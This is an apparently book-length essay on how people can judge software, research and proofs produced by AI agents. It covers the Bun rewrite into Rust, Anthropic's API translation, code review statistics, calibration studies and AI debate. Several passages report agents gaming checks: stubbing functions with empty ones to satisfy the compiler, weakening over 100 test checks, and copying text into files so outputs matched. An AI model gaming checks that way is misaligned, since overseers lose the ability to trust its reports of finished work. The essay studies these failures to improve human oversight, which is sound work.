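At BCG, consultants who overrated ChatGPT at the start gained only slightly less from it than the rest, but their tasks were designed so that it would be useful. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) revisits an earlier experiment with consultants that also included a task beyond the AI's abilities. MIT Sloan reports that using AI for such work lowered performance by 19 percentage points on average, and that the limit of AI's abilities was not obvious even to highly skilled workers.

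The BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's research arm, warned that employees using AI may not know enough to check their work and so may not notice when the tool is wrong. Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams include someone with a deep understanding of data science to evaluate what less technical colleagues produce with AI. Under this arrangement, a person with contributory expertise judges the work, and a manager with referred expertise has little to do except choose that person.

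Pirog worried that firms that hire only experts to edit AI drafts will have no way to produce new experts, and said, "You cannot develop taste or judgment without doing the work." Yet she also wanted to teach novices what makes writing good instead of how to write. IG's marketers give some support to the second idea, since they could judge articles without having written any. But they had learned to do this while working as marketers in the same department as the writers, and BCG's consultants showed no measurable learning after three hours with ChatGPT.

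## People judging software, studies and proofs made by AI agents

The technologists at IG Group each judged one short article, which they could read in full. In 2026 people had to judge much larger pieces of work by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, writing files, running programs and correcting errors. An engineer accepted a million lines of code that he had only partly read. Researchers graded agents on questions the researchers had already answered, and mathematicians received hundreds of manuscripts at once.

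### One engineer and a million lines

Bun is a free program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, outside a browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), described how AI agents translated the program from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was reporting on his employer's product.

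The old version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. In May, up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once for 11 days, and the change that Sumner accepted added about a million lines. He put the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and thought three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the same work.

Sumner wanted Rust because of how it handles memory. A program borrows memory from the computer and must return each piece exactly once. Zig leaves this to the programmer. Bun's most common problem was small leaks, where its code never returned some memory, and it occasionally crashed, for example because its code used memory it had already returned. Rust returns most memory automatically. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects ordinary code that could use memory after returning it or return it twice.

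Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. When something kept going wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions rather than editing the code himself.

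### What Sumner knew and what he read

Sumner knew Bun as well as anyone. He wrote its first version, starting by translating another program into Zig by hand. But he never says how well he knew Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* remarks that the guide makes sense to an expert in Rust, but Claude wrote it, so it is weak evidence of what Sumner knew. He had managed memory by hand for five years, so he at least knew the problems that Rust addresses.

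He relied on the two versions being alike. He asked for a translation that kept the structure of the Zig code, and wrote that "anyone who understands the original Zig code understands the mechanically translated Rust code". This is a strong claim for technical referred expertise, with Zig as the source field and Rust as the target.

Sumner checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and enforcing the guide, and he read "a lot of the code" himself alongside the original. He can't have read most of it closely, because reading a million lines at one line per second takes about 280 hours and the whole job took 264. Liu (2026), a programmer, says on his own website that no human has fully read the changes. michaellady (2026) reports in an audit, *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, that no other person formally approved them. AI agents compiled much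 of the audit, so it is better as a source of leads than as proof.

### Lines that looked the same

By July 8 the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

One bug involved an assertion, a line that stops a program if something that should be true turns out to be false. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of a program. Rust's nearest equivalent runs in the version that programmers test, but the compiler removes it from the version that users get. One of Bun's assertions also added a file to the list that Bun used to update a web page while its developer edited it. The Rust line looked the same, but the users' version no longer added the file.

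The bridge engineer made the same kind of mistake when she judged mudstone by its strength. The Zig programmer's knowledge of assertions was correct, but it depended on a condition that nobody working in Zig had any reason to mention. Comparing the versions side by side was a poor way to find this fault because the lines matched. An experienced Rust programmer would probably have noticed it.

Another fault could be found without knowing Rust. An agent had set a storage limit and left a comment in English calling the value a stand-in until a later phase, but nobody replaced it. The number of long filenames Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Apparently nobody read the comment, since any programmer who did would have asked whether the later phase had happened.

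### What the tests covered

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, and examined Bun from the outside, so the same tests could run on both the original and the translation. On one type of Linux computer, 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million checks. At first, 972 test files failed. Sumner accepted the translation once every test passed on all six types of computer and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

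In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why anyone should trust these tests to find the bugs in a million new lines, when the old version had passed them and still had the bugs that Sumner complained about. Andrew Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, so he is not neutral, but the question is a good one.

Sumner would have to answer that he used two checks for different purposes. The tests showed that Bun's features still worked, and Rust's compiler ruled out many of the memory faults that the tests had missed. This is reasonable, but both checks had gaps. The tests missed the 19 faults, and about 4 percent of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for what the compiler can't verify.

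Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarized a report on GitHub, where Bun's team shares its code. One function in the supposedly safe part of the program could leave code pointing to memory that was no longer valid, and someone proposed marking the function as unsafe. Bun's team checks a growing part of the code with Miri, a tool from Rust's developers that looks for such faults as a program runs. But Rust's developers warn that Miri can only check the runs it observes.

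Someone also had to judge the tests. Some checked that Bun gave an error instead of crashing when it read an extremely nested file. The Rust version used less memory and read the file without an error, so these tests failed. The team adjusted them, which seems sensible, but only someone who knew why a test was there could tell this change from one that hid a fault.

When Sumner asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones, which the compiler accepts. Sumner noticed this because he had been reading the agents' output, and he changed the instructions.

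### Faults after release

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began to use the Rust version on June 17, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Claude Code contained the Rust version by finding 563 Rust filenames inside the program. Prisma, a company that had run into a memory leak and a database connection fault in the old version, tested the new one for the same failures. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer who said the new version handled them perfectly. Prisma knew which failures to look for, so its test was more rigorous than general use.

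These were early results from a few users. The first stable release on the Rust code came only on August 20 (Bun, 2026). In September, Bun's list of fixes for version 1.4.1 included more than a dozen faults that version 1.4 had introduced. One fault could make a web request with a time limit of four seconds or less give up too early. The team did not attribute these faults to the translation, and version 1.4 also brought rewritten networking code and many new features. It is therefore unclear how many faults the translation caused, but the count of 19 was made before most users had tried the Rust version.

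Liu was more worried about later years. An engineer fixing a strange fault at night may face a system that nobody has ever understood. Sumner replies that the new code reads like the old. That will become less true as the team rewrites it in a more natural Rust style, and agents now do much of the work. Piirainen reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Bun's automated account made 15,800 changes in the month before the release, while Sumner made 790. Piirainen was a frustrated user, but these figures are easy to check.

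### Comparing the old program with the new

Anthropic also had Claude translate the system through which customers' software reaches its models from the programming language Python into Rust. *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, retells the company's account. In April the new version passed about 98 percent of its tests, but it gave the same output as the old system on only about a quarter of real requests. Some of those differences may have been harmless, but a manager who looked only at the test score would have thought the work was much closer to finished than it was.

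The agents had translated the tests as well as the program and weakened more than 100 of the checks so that they no longer reliably caught errors. Bun avoided this problem because its tests did not need translating.

Anthropic's engineers stopped relying on the tests. They sent real requests to the old and new systems, compared the results at each stage, and reviewed every correction the agents made. One agent got the results to match by copying a missing piece of text into the files, and an engineer rejected the change. The public service moved to the new system in September.

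The old program served as an answer key that covered far more cases than the tests did. According to michaellady, the Bun agents never compared the two versions' behavior in this way. This check works only for translations, because a new program has no predecessor to compare it with.

### Reviewing the rest of the code

Most software doesn't have a million checks or an older version to match. Programmers usually submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the program. AI has made the changes much quicker to write, but someone still has to read them.

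*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organizations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people caused it. The rate was lowest for what the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their colleagues reviewed about half of their requests in early 2024 and less than 30 percent later.

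A formal review doesn't show that the reviewer understood the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people often steered the agent instead of independently reading what it submitted. But reviewers sometimes worked harder on AI-written code than on human-written code. A study of 278,790 review conversations found 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion when the code was written by AI.

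In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had introduced what the paper calls a "2x mandate". They asked whether careless review was letting faulty AI code through. If it was, developers who submitted AI-written changes should have needed to submit more repairs soon afterwards.

It is unclear whether faults in AI-written code led to more repairs. Authors submitted a repair to the same body of code within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written change than after other changes. But people who use AI a lot may submit more of everything, so He and colleagues also counted new features, which faulty code should not affect. These were 4.8 points more common after AI-written changes. In their direct comparison, repairs rose by only 0.3 points more than features, which could easily be chance.

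This is some reassurance that AI-written changes were not especially faulty, but He and colleagues called the result only suggestive. They could not link a repair to the change it corrected, and they counted only repairs by the same author within two weeks. They would therefore have missed a fault that a colleague fixed, or one that took three months to appear, which is the kind Liu worries about in Bun.

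### Two research questions with known answers

Fewer checks of this kind exist for research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues pointed out that most tests of research agents use narrow tasks with answers a computer can verify, which leaves out open-ended research. The alternative is to send AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, whom they describe as overworked and inconsistent.

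Kirgis and colleagues chose two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. The papers' authors then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. The authors had contributory expertise in these exact questions because they had already done the work themselves.

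A researcher from a neighboring field could probably have checked that the programs ran, that the experiments finished and that the numbers in the text matched the output. It is much harder to see whether an experiment answers the question. Someone who has spent months on a problem knows which obvious approach fails, which comparison would convince a skeptic, and which result is already familiar. A researcher without that experience might reasonably assume from a tidy paper that the agent had dealt with all this. Boudreau and colleagues found that distant evaluators scored grant proposals more generously, which is consistent with this. But only the original authors graded the agents' work, so nobody knows how often a researcher from a neighboring field would have accepted it.

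The authors' closeness to the work could also have made them unfair, since they had their own answer and may have undervalued a different one. The same doubt applies to the harshest evaluators in the grant experiment. Neighbors and original authors could grade the same papers, some by agents and some by people, without knowing which were which. That would show whether the neighbors missed real faults or the authors were too strict.

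The result is also a weak guide to what agents can do in general, because it rests on only two questions and stronger models have appeared since July. The method will still be useful when the result is out of date. A manager can give an agent a question that her own staff have just settled and see how far it gets, which tells her something about how much to trust it on the next one. She can't use a shadow evaluation to judge new research, because nobody has the answer yet.

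### A proof that a computer can check

It can be hard to tell whether a mathematical proof is valid. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The questions came from leading mathematicians who already had solutions, so the judges were in much the same position as the NeurIPS authors. OpenAI, which tried the questions with its own model, acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

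Lean, a programming language, removes much of this difficulty. A person or an AI system can use it to write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a fault. A proof's author could still cheat by adding a convenient assumption to the axioms, but Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. A reader who can't follow the argument can run both checks on her own computer.

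OpenAI used Lean for ten results it published in August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as solutions to long-standing open problems or substantial progress on them. The company noze said it had no standing to judge the mathematics, but its *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) discusses how the results were guaranteed. It reports that OpenAI's document is 249 pages long and that each result comes with a proof a machine can re-check.

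In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Few institutions could find enough specialists to check 722 papers, so for now the Lean proofs are outsiders' main reason to believe any of the results.

### The wrong theorem, correctly proved

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote in Lean. It can't establish that this is the statement the mathematician had in mind. Consider the twin prime conjecture, the famous claim that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. One correct way to write it is:

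For every number N, there is a number n such that n > N and both n and n + 2 are prime.

A careless translator might write this instead:

For every number N, there is a number n such that, if n > N, then both n and n + 2 are prime.

The second version is trivial. For any N, one can choose n equal to N. Then n is not greater than N, so the condition after "if" is false, and in logic a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Lean would accept a proof of a line or two that establishes nothing about primes.

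Anyone trained in logic could spot this mistake without knowing any number theory. Other mistakes are harder to see. A theorem in geometry may rest on dozens of definitions, and if one is slightly wrong, the theorem is about the wrong objects. To notice the error, the reader has to know what specialists mean by each term. This is close to interactional expertise, because she doesn't need to be able to find or even follow the proof. But she has to be fluent in the mathematics, which Collins's test for passing as a physicist left out.

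The danger is greater when the same system does everything. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of the August work, in which a model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the formal versions. If the model had misunderstood a problem at the start, the manuscript and the Lean version could agree because they shared the same misunderstanding.

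### Whether anyone had already proved it

A correct proof of the intended theorem may still be of little use. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had found existing solutions. Lean would not have caught this, because it checks only whether a proof is valid, but people who knew the literature could.

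Quanta Magazine describes a mathematician named van Doorn who took up one of Erdős's problems in October 2025 and made progress without AI. He wanted to finish his projects while the results could still be his own. A manager would depend on a machine's check, but mathematicians like him can judge for themselves whether a result is new, whether its method might work elsewhere, and whether the problem was hard or merely neglected.

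The best evidence that a result matters is that other mathematicians use it. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By August, OpenAI reported that the disproof had inspired further work in mathematics and computer science, a claim outsiders can check by looking at the later papers. The 722 manuscripts will take much longer to sort. A manager choosing the important ones would need specialists in each subject, and Li's study of grant reviewers suggests that each specialist would tend to favor their own subject.

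### How much knowledge each check replaces

Lean replaces the most expertise. Once it has checked a proof and someone has confirmed that the formal statement says what was intended, a director who never studied mathematics has as much reason as a professor to believe the statement is true. Bun's tests replaced less, because they covered only the situations that somebody had thought to test. Sumner still needed to know Bun well to judge whether the tests were enough, and he needed to apply more knowledge of Rust than he did to catch the faults they missed. In the shadow evaluations, the authors relied on their own knowledge to check the work.

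The order follows how precisely people can define a good result in advance. A mathematician can state a theorem in a line, and a translated program should do what the old one did. Nobody can specify a good answer to an open research question in a form that a computer could check. So checks give a manager the least help in deciding whether a piece of research has found anything out, which is where she most needs judgment.

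People may also be tempted to stop looking when they have a strong check. The engineers who assessed Columbia relied on a formula far outside the range in which it had been tested. Sumner's agents got past the compiler with empty functions, Anthropic's agents weakened the tests they were supposed to pass, and a Lean proof can establish a meaningless statement. In each case, someone needed to remember what the check was for, which takes some knowledge of the work, though less than doing it would.

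It also matters who wrote the check. Bun's tests were older than the translation, and people outside the project could run the same programs on both versions. Anthropic's agents rewrote their own tests, and OpenAI's model wrote its own formal statements. A manager too new to a field to tell whether a test is good can still ask who wrote it, whether the agent could change it, and whether anyone has run it on work known to be wrong.

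## Can a manager read an AI system as one reads a scientist?

A manager who hands an AI agent an open research question gets back a report that no test or proof can check. With a scientist, she could use referred discrimination, her sense of when a specialist is overselling his own approach and disparaging his rivals'. She developed this sense by hearing such claims from other scientists and seeing how they turned out.

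A manager's skill at reading scientists depends on several facts about them. How they talk is related in a fairly stable way to how reliable they are. Their colleagues remember their records. They lose something when a claim fails, and they have rivals who will object to it. Collins and colleagues, who defined the skill, did not list these conditions, but they classed everyday judgments of an expert's demeanor as too unreliable to contribute to a technical decision. AI systems meet some of these conditions badly and could meet others better than people do.

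### Confident words

A chatbot's answer usually comes with a fluent explanation. In an experiment, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much people can learn from that explanation. Their paper, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with an AI system's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some participants got exam questions on subjects they mostly didn't know, and others got trivia.

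A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, which the participants never saw. They called this the model's confidence and compared it with the participants' estimates.

One comparison concerned calibration. Confidence is well calibrated if the answers that people rate at 70 percent turn out to be right 70 percent of the time. The researchers sorted the ratings into bands and calculated

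error = Σ (n ÷ N) × |average confidence − share correct|

where n is the number of ratings in a band and N is the total. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and 50 percent sure of another 100, of which 50 are right. Her error is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0, or 0.15.

The other comparison measured discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The participants were also much worse calibrated than the models, mainly because they trusted the answers too much in the case of the exam questions.

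Poor calibration is easier to fix. A manager who finds that she trusts AI answers too much can take 20 points off every estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. But the answers stay ranked in the same order, so she is no better at picking out the ones to doubt. An experienced manager knows when to discount a scientist's claim as well as by how much, but the explanations gave participants very little help in judging when to discount an AI's.

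In a second experiment, the explanations opened with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure" and came in three lengths. Participants sensibly placed less trust in explanations that sounded uncertain. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the ratings for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. So people can read an AI system's manner if someone makes that manner reflect the system's confidence.

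The gaps may be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Two of the three models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, were also out of date by the time the paper appeared in the journal.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were worse calibrated about answers they had generated than about the same kind of answers supplied by a user. The difference was largest, at 26.8 percent on average, when the models expressed their confidence in words. A manager who already discounts a scientist's enthusiasm for his own proposal would do well to treat a model's confidence in its own answer the same way. She could also paste the answer into a new conversation as if it were hers and ask how likely it is to be right.

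People don't believe everything a machine produces, though. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 out of 5 and in the AI's at 3.41. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an AI system's confidence poorly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Appropriate switching increased by 12 percent when explanations pointed to specific evidence in the question, which people can check in a way they can't check tone.

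### Fluent answers from fringe physics

An AI system can also sound the same while becoming far less reliable. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two altered versions of ChatGPT, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive of physics outside the mainstream, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to cite the archive. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject.

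The physicists on the team marked most of the altered versions' answers at or near zero and gave the ordinary ChatGPT much higher marks. The altered versions' answers were still fluent and detailed, and a user who did not know about the setup would have found no sign of it in the prose. The team called this a demonstration, and its evidence is limited because the same physicists chose the papers, set the questions and gave the marks. The team also assumed, without testing, that laypeople would find the answers convincing.

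Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain why a gravitational-wave physicist would not have made this mistake. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of detectors. One called it professionally done, but none pursued it. They had not heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and physicists had long ago stopped taking attacks on relativity seriously. Scientists learn such cues mainly by talking to one another, and Collins and Thorne argue that language models have no access to those conversations.

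Language models usually follow the mainstream view in technical subjects because it dominates the written record. When Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, all of them answered no. They are more likely to depart from the mainstream on questions that few people have written about, which are also the questions a director of research most often has to decide.

### What a good record predicts

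A model's track record ought to be a manager's best evidence about it. Steyvers and colleagues ran two of the models in their study on all 14,042 questions in a standard collection. No manager has that much evidence about a scientist she is thinking of hiring, and she can repeat the test on a model whenever she likes.

But a record is useful only if success on one task predicts success on another. Managers have a good sense of which abilities go together in people. Someone whose friend is fussy about grammar, for example, will expect the friend to write good sentences too. Keyon Vafa and two colleagues found that people form beliefs about a model's knowledge in much the same way, according to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*. This kind of inference is much less safe with a model. At Boston Consulting Group, consultants who had just used ChatGPT for data science were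 more confident than other consultants that it could solve problems it could not.

Collins's team showed how uneven the record of language models can be. They asked a panel of models to write up, for a physics journal, LIGO's supposed detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of ten. Only one or two pointed out that neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole, because its waves would be too low in frequency. The same models gave reasonable, if bland, accounts of how detectors like LIGO work, so a manager who had tested them on those accounts would have been too confident about the write-up.

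The question was a trap, and Collins's team admitted that setting it took a good deal of expertise. But a manager new to a field can easily set one by accident, because she may not know that her question contains a mistake, which a specialist would normally point out.

### What the speaker stands to lose

A scientist who oversells an approach may win the funding, but if the approach fails, his colleagues will remember who promoted it. This risk limits how far he exaggerates, and a manager who knows what he stands to gain can allow for the exaggeration. An AI system has no career to protect, so the same risk does not restrain it.

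*More problems of large language models* (2026), a follow-up to a paper by Collins, sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds, including failures of reflexivity. Collins and Thorne say people assess their own expertise before they make a claim and language models don't. Measurements by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this claim is too strong. The probabilities inside the models separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the models' explanations didn't include this information.

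One reason may be that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, suspect, but did not test, that this produces explanations that satisfy readers whether or not the answer is right. If they are right, the manager is like someone whose adviser owes his job entirely to how much previous managers enjoyed his reports. She would trust such an adviser much less, but would have trouble deciding which of his claims to doubt.

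### Objections on request

Scientists have rivals whether or not a manager wants to hear from them. With AI, she has to ask for the objections. Palod and colleagues tested a simple way to do this. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems with answers by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly, and they saw one of five kinds of supporting text:

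| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. Arguments for and against made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The summary did both by smaller margins, according to the figures from Palod and colleagues, although they say that no other format did. The written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so the seven-point drop in accepted wrong answers could easily be chance.

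People who thought they might solve a problem given more time correctly judged 64 percent of answers when they saw both sides, compared with 47 percent when they saw only the answer. Those who had no idea how to solve it improved less, from 47 to 57 percent. This is slight evidence that people who know something about a subject get more out of hearing both sides.

A more elaborate method is AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Early results were mixed, according to the summary in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates about reading passages did not help judges in 2022. Later debates helped when the debaters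 could see a text that the judge couldn't. A 2024 study found that without that advantage, judges who heard a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered the question without one.

Two later experiments tested people who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held skeptical ones. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for one side, which was correct half the time. Participants could question the AI in both kinds of session. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

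The single adviser changed people's minds 75 percent of the time when it argued for the truth against someone who had started out wrong, and 51 percent of the time when it argued for a falsehood against someone who had started out right.

Rahman and colleagues also measured confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always claimed to be 50 percent sure would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, so those who heard a single adviser would have scored better by claiming to be 50 percent sure every time.

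Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", and about half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Each person read one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a session with one adviser.

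This supports the earlier finding, but not as strongly as the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group started ten points behind the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve. Random guessing is right about half the time, so part of the rise from 41.3 percent could come from people who began to doubt their first answer without recognizing the right one. With roughly 100 people in each of the five conditions, a final score of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than chance.

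In the same experiment, judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, but they were only 28 percent of all judgments. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate in groups did not help. A manager with several colleagues available should therefore have each of them read both sides and vote separately.

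### When AI judges AI

A manager might also ask another model to judge the debate for her, but Carro and colleagues found this unreliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop could be due to chance.

They also set up panels of seven AI judges, gave some of them a false belief about the topic, and had them discuss the question. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. When the judges were different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. So a second opinion from a copy of the same model is much less useful than one from a different model, as Barish learned more from rival detector projects than he would have from another member of LIGO's isolated team.

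AI debaters still differ from scientific rivals. A scientist usually defends an approach because he believes in it, so a manager can learn a little from his enthusiasm. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater its side, and each would have argued the opposite side just as firmly. The judge therefore learns nothing from their manner and has to weigh the arguments, which requires some grasp of the subject. The habit of hearing more than one side before deciding does carry over from managing scientists.

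### When the model changes

A manager learns to read scientists over years, and a scientist who exaggerated last year will probably exaggerate next year. AI models change much faster. All the AI systems in these experiments, including Claude Opus 4.5, already have successors.

Collins and Thorne give a reason to distrust even the improvements. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, but about a year later language models could solve it. They think this happened because people had written about the puzzle or developers had corrected the answer by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning. They invented a new version, and the models' answers again differed starkly from people's. They expect that gap to close in the same way. If they are right, a manager who has learned a model's typical mistakes will see those mistakes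 disappear while similar ones remain wherever nobody has written about them.

This explanation fits puzzles better than research. The proofs of open problems that OpenAI published in August and October, many of them checked by computer, are hard to explain by models catching up with what people had already written. But whether a new model is really better or has only lost its familiar faults, a manager can no longer rely on what she knew about the old one to decide where to look for mistakes.

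A manager has an advantage with AI models that she lacks with a new scientist, because she can run the same shadow evaluation on each new model the day it arrives, using questions her specialists have already settled. She then relies on a testing routine rather than her skill in reading people, but she still needs specialists who know the answers.

She should also repeat the test when anyone changes how the model is set up. Ten papers and a page of instructions were enough to ruin ChatGPT's physics without changing its name or style. So she needs to ask who set the system up, what documents and instructions they gave it, and how they know it works. Her skill at reading scientists applies here, because the answers come from people with reputations and products to promote. When Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, a manager who had spent years listening to scientists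 champion their own methods would have asked who had checked.
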